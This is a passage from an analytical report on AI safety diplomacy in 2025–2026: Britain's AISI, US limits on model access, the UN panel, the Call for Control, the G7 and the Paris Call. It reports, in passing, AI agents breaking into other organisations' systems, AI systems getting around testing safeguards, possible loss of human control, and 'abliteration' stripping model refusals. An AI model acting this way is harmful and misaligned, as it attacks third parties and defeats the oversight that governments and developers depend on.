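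Kyle also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Dario Amodei, who had just called the Paris summit a missed opportunity, promised to keep working closely with AISI on evaluating models. So at least one leading company did not treat Britain as less credible that week.

### The bill that did not appear

The Labour government took office in July 2024 promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. According to The Guardian, ministers first planned a short bill requiring those companies to give AISI their models for testing, and hoped to publish it before Christmas. In late February 2025, about two weeks after the refusal, the newspaper reported that the bill would not appear before the summer. Its Labour sources said that ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less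 attractive to AI companies. In June the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright.

That bill never came. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, a legal briefing from September 2026, found no progress on it under Andy Burnham, who had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister that July. The briefing also describes an earlier fight between the two houses of Parliament over AI and copyright in a separate bill on data.

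The postponement matters more than the new name because it left AISI dependent on the companies' goodwill, but it is hard to blame on the refusal. Ministers had missed their Christmas target before Trump took office, and the AI plan they published in January was mostly about growth. The longer delays came after Paris, but signing the Paris Statement would not have obliged anyone to legislate, and the worries about Trump and investment would have been the same.

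The European Union signed the declaration, but Shamir and Khullar (2025) point out in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* that it withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 and was considering whether to postpone parts of its AI Act. They describe a general move by governments away from safety and towards innovation and competition. Britain would probably have joined that move even if it had signed.

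### How close to Washington?

In September 2025, seven months after Paris, Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal during Trump's state visit. This non-binding memorandum on AI, quantum computing and nuclear power provided for AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, to work together on measuring and understanding the most advanced models. The deal shows that the two countries could still agree on a joint text about frontier AI, and that the British government valued a technology agreement with Trump. It doesn't show whether refusing to sign in Paris hurt Britain with anyone else, because the United States had refused too.

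Downing Street had told reporters in February, "This isn't about the US", according to The Independent. The reports about the AI bill make that denial difficult to accept in full. If ministers were holding back a law partly to keep in line with the Trump administration, they almost certainly had it in mind when they decided on the declaration two weeks earlier. Herbie Bradley's advice to consider refusing if the Americans did, and Britain's later signature alongside them in New Delhi, also suggest that the US position was a factor.

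But the two governments acted differently on frontier AI. Britain took over as the Network's coordinator as American involvement shrank, and it stayed on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report after the United States was no longer listed. It also kept funding what the AI Security Institute describes as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security, which a government that shared Vance's impatience with safety could easily have cut.

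The most likely explanation is that British ministers thought the Paris text was poor, expected little from it, and saw no reason to annoy the White House by signing it without the United States. They followed Washington on declarations, where they gave up little, and also on legislation, where they gave up more. They set their own policy on testing. This explanation is an inference from what they did, and cabinet papers might one day contradict it.

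Refusing to sign did not earn Britain lasting American goodwill, if that was the aim. American officials suspended work on the technology deal in December 2025 over trade disputes. Nine months later, the White House interfered with AISI's most valuable asset.

### Money, staff and access to unreleased models

AISI is well funded by the standards of government AI testing. In September 2026 Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* put its annual budget at about £66 million and its technical staff at more than 100, many of whom had taken a pay cut to leave companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth as much, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In December 2025 AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which collected its findings on how fast the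 leading models were improving. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, calls it the most robust public evidence on the subject from any government body. Leung was judging her own institute's work, but few other governments had the staff to attempt such a report.

Access to companies' models is a better measure of AISI's standing than money, because companies can refuse it. In late 2024, before the Paris summit, AISI and the American institute jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 ahead of their release. AISI kept such access after the refusal. It got early access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release in September 2026, as a Cabinet Office spokesperson told the Press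 Association (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

That same month AISI had its first serious setback when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, though similar American organisations had received it. AISI had never been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

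Politico then reported that the White House was behind the change. The Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. An American official said this was "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had already told a parliamentary committee about the missing model. He stressed that the institute's "trusted relationships" still let it test models that represented jumps in capability across the industry.

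On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request, so developers could again share models with AISI before release without offending the White House (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister.

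Nobody in these reports connects the loss of access with Paris, and a link would be strange, because the United States had refused to sign too. The motive was American control over American technology. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that earlier in the year the administration had temporarily stopped Anthropic from offering its newest models to any foreigner. The Labour MP's description of Britain as "downstream of the US" was true of AISI for about six weeks.

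The episode also makes abandoning the bill look more damaging. Narayan could only ask, because AISI had no legal right to test models. If Parliament had given it that right in 2025, Anthropic would at least have had to weigh a British law against an American request, though it might still have obeyed Washington or kept the model out of Britain.

Britain kept the credibility that Dudfield feared it would lose, but it proved less independent than it had looked. Companies continued to give AISI their models when their own government allowed it, and American officials allowed it again after a British minister complained.

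### Canada signs again

Canada signed the Paris Statement, but Britain's refusal did not stop the two countries from cooperating on AI. They had announced a partnership on the science of AI safety in May 2024. According to Shamir and Khullar, at the G7 summit in June 2025, four months after the refusal, they agreed on further cooperation between their institutes and on a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian AI company.

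The governments renewed the partnership in October 2026. The text, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer published, covers three areas. The governments will work on security standards that each can recognise. They will share more information, using the Five Eyes intelligence alliance for sensitive reports. Their experts will also regularly compare what they know about the abilities of frontier models, new risks and testing methods.

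Some of this is tentative. The two sides will only be "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and the agreement contains nothing about money. But it goes further on frontier AI than anything in the Paris Statement. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had just signed the Call for Control at the United Nations, so his government cared about international texts on frontier AI. It evidently did not consider Britain a poor partner for refusing to sign the Paris Statement.

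### Autumn 2026: pressure for a law

After OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems, members of Parliament began to press for legislation. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prohibit artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines this as an AI system that could seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities responsible. The bill would also restrict the resources someone might use to build one. Its second reading, the first debate on its principles, was due on 13 November. However, the government didn't back it, and such bills rarely become law.

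Narayan first answered that Britain hardly needed a ban. He argued at the Labour conference that the country lacked the power supply and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought he was overstating the law, because developers who train models on unlicensed material risk being sued by the copyright owners but have not usually committed a crime. Narayan's answer also did not address the main danger to Britain, which comes from models that companies build abroad.

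His tone changed within days. In a speech reported on 13 October, he said, "We will legislate wherever necessary", and told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in his plans (IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

The government then proposed a testing power after all, in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords and was meant mainly to protect essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. In October, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), ministers added a clause that would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes the bill in that form, Britain will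 have a power close to the one ministers shelved in 2025, but with a wider reach. On 30 November the government was still promising to pass the bill.

Such a clause would be hard to reconcile with a policy of never upsetting Washington, because most of the companies it would affect are American and Vance had objected in Paris to foreign rules for them. Ministers drafted it after a summer of incidents and after learning how easily AISI could lose access.

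### Burnham's warning

In July 2026 the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, described AI as "largely peripheral" for Burnham. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that month that he had abolished the department responsible for AI and that members of the House of Lords had demanded to know what would happen to its strategy and funding. But he gave Narayan a seat at the cabinet table, and in September he told the UN General Assembly that he wanted Britain to act as an "honest broker" in drawing up a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI.

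On 30 November Burnham went before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the House of Commons' select committees. He brought a letter that AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, had sent him the day before. The government published it that afternoon as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They did not know whether AI might eventually build better AI without human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. They stressed how unsure they were, but believed that if development continued as it was going, AI might outgrow people's means of supervising and controlling it. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript by one of the MPs who questioned him, includes the passages he read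 out.

The directors also wrote that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). According to a Politico report summarised in UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, the directors added that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun.

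Burnham told the committee that humans had to remain in control of AI, and proposed four principles for an international agreement. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, possibly from inside the companies. And AI should serve the public good and be kept from people who would misuse it.

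He wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" along these lines. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and will host the group's leaders in Manchester on 27 and 28 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until then. AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, and he offered its expertise to other countries. At home he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and the Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils (Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)).

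His reasons were recent. A cyberattack, which he believed involved AI tools, had just forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline. Organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He had spoken to Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier, and told the MPs that even people in the companies were becoming worried. Downing Street's announcement does not mention Paris.

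### A reversal, or the same position?

In February 2025 Downing Street objected that the Paris Statement offered too little "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security. Burnham's four principles address both complaints. They cover control, incident reporting and outside checks, all of which the Paris text left out, and AISI's standards are supposed to supply the technical detail. A minister from 2025 could plausibly say that Britain had been waiting for this kind of declaration. AISI dates back to the earlier Conservative government that hosted the Bletchley summit, and Burnham credited his predecessor Rishi Sunak for it.

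Britain has not reversed its view of frontier AI risk. It considered severe risks important in 2023, kept testing for them through 2025, and was more vocal about them in 2026.

British diplomacy has changed a good deal. For more than a year after Paris, Britain made little public effort to get a stronger text. Now it is proposing one, and it signed the Paris Call on AI safety three weeks before Burnham's evidence. Burnham is also asking for something Trump has mocked. When the prime minister called for global principles in September, Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". The Starmer government had avoided such public disagreements over AI.

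Even so, Burnham has been careful. In the same UN speech he announced a partnership with the United States on using AI to defend critical infrastructure, as klaipeda.diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas* reported. He also told the MPs that he was borrowing the word "guardrails" from Trump. He knows that AISI's access to the best models can depend on an American official's decision.

A new prime minister, the hacking incidents and AISI's own findings are enough to explain the change. The 2025 refusal neither caused nor hindered it. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week, complained that Burnham had come late to the subject, and attributed Burnham's change of mind to the cyberattack and AISI's letter.

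The G20 works by consensus and the United States is a member, so Burnham cannot get his compact through it without American agreement. The Americans accepted the New Delhi Declaration after its drafters had left out safety, risk and global governance, and they may want the same omissions again. Burnham would then have to choose between a weak text that the United States would sign and a stronger one, outside the G20, that it would not. His predecessor did not face that choice in Paris, because the Americans refused to sign even a weak text.

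## The United Nations: scientific panel, global dialogue and the Call for Control

The governments that signed the Paris Statement reaffirmed their support for two UN projects, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue about how to govern it. The General Assembly voted on the panel's members on 12 February 2026, a year and a day after the United States and Britain declined to sign the statement. The vote makes it possible to compare their refusal in Paris with what they did when the subject came up again.

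### The panel and the dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and is to publish an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. It assesses existing research instead of doing its own. Its work overlaps with that of the International AI Safety Report, but the panel is a UN body and covers AI's benefits as well as its dangers. El Salvador and Estonia co-chair the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments discuss how to govern the technology.

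Both projects originated before Paris. According to a UN timeline, an advisory body to the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for global governance of AI in 2023, and governments provided the mandate for it in the Global Digital Compact in 2024. The General Assembly created the panel by resolution in 2025, after negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica.

Guterres then proposed 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by three UN bodies (AP, 2026). Most are AI experts, but the group also includes the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Two members are American and two are Chinese.

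### 117 votes to 2

The United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 names. According to the UN (2026), 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine said it objected to a Russian member of the panel. A group of developing countries regretted that a vote had been held.

The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, argued that the UN had neither the authority nor the expertise for such a panel. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and complained that it had chosen the panel's members in a "non-transparent way". She said the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and offered to work with "like-minded nations" instead. She objected to the Global Dialogue on the same grounds. Eight days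 later in New Delhi, Kratsios rejected global governance of AI altogether.

She was presumably thinking mainly of China. By July, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) was describing a growing gap between the United States and China.

Britain did not vote with the United States. It was not among the four countries that opposed the list or abstained, so it either voted in favour or was one of the 72 UN members that did not vote. A vote in favour is more likely, since AP reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia supported the panel. Cyprus welcomed the panel in a statement on behalf of the EU and others, including Israel, which also had not signed the Paris Statement.

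The refusal in Paris foreshadowed what the United States would do at the UN, but not what the other countries that had not signed would do. That fits the reasons reported at the time. The United States disliked the declaration's support for multilateral institutions. Britain complained that the text was too vague about global governance, which did not imply that it wanted less global governance.

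### Was the refusal only a symptom?

American opposition to a UN role in AI was visible before 11 February 2025. If The Times was right, American negotiators had insisted during the drafting that the Paris Statement not mention the United Nations. Trump had also ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement on his first day in office, three weeks before the summit. His administration was therefore likely to object to a new UN body on AI, a technology it considered its own.

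The opposition is harder to trace further back, because the UN received its mandate on AI from the Global Digital Compact in 2024, when Biden was president. The American position changed when Trump took office, before the Paris summit.

If Vance had signed the Paris Statement, Lovelace would have been voting a year later against a panel that her own government had promised to support. That would have been embarrassing, but an administration that had just left the World Health Organization would probably have accepted it. Lovelace's reasons concerned sovereignty, competence and authoritarian influence, and she could have given the same ones if the United States had signed.

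The refusal doesn't seem to have discouraged anyone else either. Washington's objection gave every American ally in Europe an excuse to abstain, but only Ukraine did.

The panel has mattered more for frontier risk than its short mention in the Paris Statement suggested. In June 2026 it warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm". On 21 September it published a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), and said that current safeguards were "unravelling". Critics had good reason to call the Paris text empty on these subjects in February 2025, because nobody could have known what the panel would write about. Still, one of the statement's vaguer promises led, through an earlier compact, to official UN advice on losing control of AI.

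### What the Call for Control asks for

On the same day as the panel's warning, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (the Call for Control; President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the UN in New York. It addressed human control of AI, a subject the drafters in Paris had avoided. The Call for Control said that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems, that development might outpace people's ability to manage the risks, and that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

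The Call for Control made three demands. First, companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before they deploy a model, and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Second, governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Third, UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI systems reach certain levels of capability.

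Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison goes further than the text, in which the leaders only ask UN members to "explore" the idea.

The Call for Control is a non-binding declaration, although the Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described the leaders as urging "binding safety measures". As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out, the leaders did not create an agency, define the thresholds or set up a testing regime. They also asked companies for "mandatory" testing, which is odd because only a government can make a test mandatory. They proposed no thresholds for severe risk, more than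 two years after governments agreed in Seoul to identify them.

Even so, the Call for Control is a much stronger text on frontier AI than the Paris Statement, which does not mention the subject. A government that signs the Call says publicly that frontier models are dangerous if badly managed, that outsiders should test them before release, and that an international body might need to check.

### Who signed

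The first list has 22 names, but they represent only 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. This has caused some confusion. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission, while the Future of Life Institute counted 22 countries.

| Signatories on 21 September 2026 | Had they signed the Paris Statement? |
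|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, United Arab Emirates | Yes |
| Bahrain, Iceland, Moldova, Turkey | No |
| European Commission | Yes, through the European Union |

Of the 20 countries that first signed the Call for Control, 16 had also signed the Paris declaration, according to the list of Paris signatories on the Canadian prime minister's website. The other 42 countries that signed in Paris, including China, India, Japan and France, were not among the Call's first signatories. Only eight of the EU's 27 member states signed the Call in their own names.

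France was absent but probably not indifferent, since Macron pressed for stronger controls on AI in New York the next day and France launched its own text seven weeks later. Singapore was the only signatory from East, South or South-East Asia. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the risks cross borders and that "effective safeguards will require international cooperation", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The leaders left the Call open for others to endorse.

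Turkey signed the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign the Paris Statement or the New Delhi Declaration, and then signed the Call for Control. Not signing in Paris did not mean it had lost interest in frontier AI.

Twelve Western governments on the list, including Germany, Canada and Australia, endorsed a stronger text 19 months after the two refusals, without waiting for the United States. That counts against the view that the refusals ended Western agreement on frontier risk.

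The absence of the United States from the agreement is not strong evidence that the Paris refusal was a real break, because Trump had his own reasons to stay out. Two days before the launch he vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. At the General Assembly on 22 September he repeated that worries about AI were a "hoax" and said he would resist attempts to rein the technology in, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). Vance's signature on a declaration about inclusive AI would not have made Trump more willing to accept an international inspectorate. The absence does show how much the Western position had weakened by 2026. A critic could fairly say the agreement isn't worth much, since American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models and neither government signed it, though both had signed at Bletchley.

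The breach of Hugging Face in July is a far more obvious stimulus for the Call for Control than the refusal to sign in Paris the year before. Støre attributed the initiative to concerns that people at AI companies had expressed about increasingly capable systems, and the text refers to recent incidents. The refusal might still have helped. In Paris, 58 countries issued a declaration that the United States would not sign and suffered no serious consequences, so Stubb and Støre could reasonably have thought it was worth trying again, though neither is on record as saying so.

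### Why Britain stayed out

The British government does not appear to have given a reason for not signing the Call for Control. Its 2025 objections to the Paris declaration would not apply to this text, which is mostly about governance and security and proposes an institution. Three of the four principles Burnham set out in November have close counterparts in the Call for Control, so he could have endorsed those three in September by signing it.

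Britain made the same choice as the United States all three times. It declined to sign the Paris declaration, which it called too weak, signed an even weaker text in New Delhi, and did not join a strong one in New York.

Burnham had several reasons to avoid annoying Washington that week. He was in New York for his first meeting with Trump and had a defence partnership on AI to announce, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA*. The White House had also not yet withdrawn its request that companies hold back new models from AISI.

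He may also have preferred a different route to an agreement. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Politico, reported that he planned to broker one through the G20. The day after the launch he told the General Assembly, "We are America's closest ally", and also stressed Britain's ties with the EU. If he wants to mediate between the two, he has some reason not to sign a text that most of the EU supports and the United States rejects. He also told the Assembly that governments must heed warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence, which puts him closer to Stubb and Støre than to Trump.

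These are guesses about motive, but they all concern September 2026. If Starmer had signed the Paris Statement, Burnham would have faced the same American president, with the same power over AISI's access to models.

### Too much, or too little?

Campaigners mostly thought the Call for Control did not go far enough. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, said politicians were losing control of the companies, not the technology (reported in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could act immediately by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking. He thought the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the companies' irresponsible behaviour.

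Anthony Aguirre, who now heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the week's appeals but also wanted national action. In his *Statement* of 24 September (Aguirre, 2026), he called for licences before companies develop or release a model, liability for the harm it causes, and a halt to recursive self-improvement. He wanted countries to close their markets to companies that could not meet basic safety requirements.

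Spielkamp's objection applies well to the EU, which has both a law and a large market. Less than three weeks after the Commission's president signed the Call for Control, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. If she is right, the EU doesn't need a new institution to protect itself. An international body would add more for most of the other signatories, which have no comparable law. Kenya or Moldova, for example, could put little pressure on an American company by closing its own market.

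AI companies asked for some of the same things. On 23 September Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council and called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The US president had rejected any international scheme to govern AI the day before. Six days after the briefing, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord, which gives other countries no role. Their own government had offered them the accord, and signing it did not require them to give up on other agreements.

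On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, proposed a more specific version of the institution, an international body that would set standards for containing AI systems with strong hacking abilities and keep a register of serious security incidents. They wanted developers to keep frontier models cut off from outside networks at first. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mostly engineering failures.

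### A Russian draft in November

In late November the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial matters, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that the United States and the EU had both objected to it. The draft came from Russia and supported the work of the panel and the Global Dialogue, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ.

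In February only two countries had opposed the panel's members, but now 57 voted against a text that endorsed the panel. The EU had welcomed the panel, so it probably objected to the draft's wording or sponsor, and the vote doesn't show that the Europeans had come to share the American view.

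## France's 2026 attempt: the G7 group and the Paris Call on AI safety

In 2026 France held the rotating presidency of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies that includes the United States and Britain, and used it to try again for an international agreement on AI. Macron was again the host, and the American and British governments again had to decide whether to sign. This time the French wanted a text about frontier AI, which the Paris Statement did not cover.

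### Evian

The G7's digital ministers took a modest first step in Paris on 29 May, agreeing to further discussions on "a mutual understanding of AI risk assessment frameworks", according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*. They also talked about cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

By the time the leaders met in Evian on 15 June, an argument over access to American models had overshadowed testing. Three days earlier, Anthropic had taken its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a US order that barred foreigners from using them. The models are powerful tools for finding software security flaws, so other governments wanted them for their own defences. Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) quotes Macron as saying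 it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but that the order was a "strictly nationalist" reaction.

The leaders discussed a way around the order, in which the United States would let "trusted partners" use its best models. According to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), the partners could be countries or companies, and supporters argued that the scheme would help the West stay ahead of China. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, citing Bloomberg, reported that Macron was also working on a "platform" where democracies would set common standards and share information on cybersecurity. France proposed something similar that autumn.

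AI executives joined the leaders for lunch on the last day. Sam Altman of OpenAI told them, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Altman wanted an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing and analyse the risks impartially.

The G7 leaders then pledged closer coordination on frontier AI in a joint statement. They asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study the technology's effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs. Some of this work has continued. In October Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the G7 planned to rehearse its response to AI risks in the financial system, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

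Sixteen months after the refusal in Paris, the G7, including the United States, still produced a joint text on frontier AI at Evian. This counts against the view that the refusal ended Western agreement. But the text was mostly about the economy, and was described as a task for officials rather than a promise to test anything.

### The group Washington would not join

France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, wanted the G7 to go further and proposed a high-level group that would test the most advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. She held two ministerial meetings, in September and October, to win commitments to it. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said on 22 September that he too had talked to his counterparts about setting up an organisation for AI safety.

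The online meeting on 20 October ended without a joint statement. France instead published a chair's statement, which does not need the other members' approval. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the statement included the high-level group only as an option.

Le Hénanff told a French Senate hearing on 4 November that the United States was not willing, for now, to issue a statement with the other six countries, and had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. She regretted this and proposed reopening the talks in December. Meanwhile, France would carry on with other Europeans, using its national AI evaluation institute, INESIA, and Inria, a public research institute for computing. Politico Europe broke the story, and UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026) and the Greek newspaper To Pontiki summarised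 its report.

An anonymous White House official told Politico that the body France proposed was vaguely defined and that the administration worried about unnecessary bureaucracy. The official pointed to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, the task force led by Jay Clayton, as the American way of bringing government and industry together.

The complaint about vagueness may be fair. Le Hénanff described what the group would do, but the reports of her testimony don't mention who would staff it, who would pay for it, or how it would obtain models from companies. But a government that liked the idea could have asked for those details, and the worry about bureaucracy was older than the proposal. SITA's *Washington odmieta globálne riadenie umelej inteligencie, varuje pred „byrokratickou kontrolou* reported that Michael Kratsios had warned against bureaucratic and centralised control of AI in New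 Delhi in February. Two months earlier, he had told G7 ministers in Montreal that complete deregulation would not work either. However, the White House wanted rules "tailored to each nation's priorities", according to Fox News' *White House official presses allies to free AI from innovation-killing regulations*. A joint testing group would have fit poorly with that policy however carefully France designed it.

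The request to wait for the American assessment is probably better evidence of the motive. In September the White House had also made Britain's AISI wait for American tests, and it reportedly backed down only shortly before the October meeting. Since American companies build most of the leading models, Le Hénanff's group would mainly have tested American products, and Washington may have wanted to keep testing them first.

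None of these reasons concerns the Paris Statement. If Vance had signed it, the United States would have endorsed some phrases about inclusion and international coordination, but it could still have said that the French group was badly designed and that American tests came first.

Still, the failure of the G7 group is much better evidence of a Western split over frontier risk than the American and British refusal to sign in February 2025. The proposal was about testing dangerous models, all the countries involved were allies, and by Le Hénanff's account only one refused to agree. The split she described dates from the autumn of 2026, after the same seven governments had agreed a statement in June.

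### What the signatories promised in November

On 9 November, five days after the Senate hearing, Macron chaired a meeting of about 50 people, some in Paris and some by video. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom took part, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. So did the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, officials from the UN and the OECD, and the heads of several AI companies. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (the Paris Call on AI safety), a declaration that governments, companies and research groups could sign.

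The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens by listing the earlier efforts it was meant to build on, including the Seoul commitments, the meeting in Evian, September's UN Security Council meeting on AI and the Call for Control. The Paris Statement is not on the list, although France also hosted the 2025 summit that produced it. The omission suggests that even the hosts found nothing in the statement worth carrying over into an agreement on frontier AI.

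The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) sets out three commitments. The signatories agreed to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and testing methods. It would focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. The signatories recognised that the Network could help make results comparable between countries. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which might hold testing tools and stress-test results.

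The signatories also committed to accountability, promising to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent outsiders checking. Developers promised to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know about, and to have "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", including during training and when only their own staff are using a model. Several of the 2026 incidents happened in that period. Governments recognised a need for laws that make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders.

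The words "within their control" matter for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a developer cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. The signatories also acknowledged the related danger that users can strip out a model's safeguards, for example by "abliteration", a way of editing a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. They promised no particular remedy, and wanted to preserve the benefits of open models for research and safety.

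The last commitment is to share information and give early warning about serious cyber incidents, incidents in which people lose control of an AI system, and other signs that serious harm may be coming. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers. The language is weak on the main point, however, because the signatories only "recognize the value" of better reporting between companies and governments, and of exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. Le Hénanff had wanted a group that would exchange such reports, but she admitted defeat in the G7 five days before France obtained this weaker commitment.

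### CeSIA's complaint

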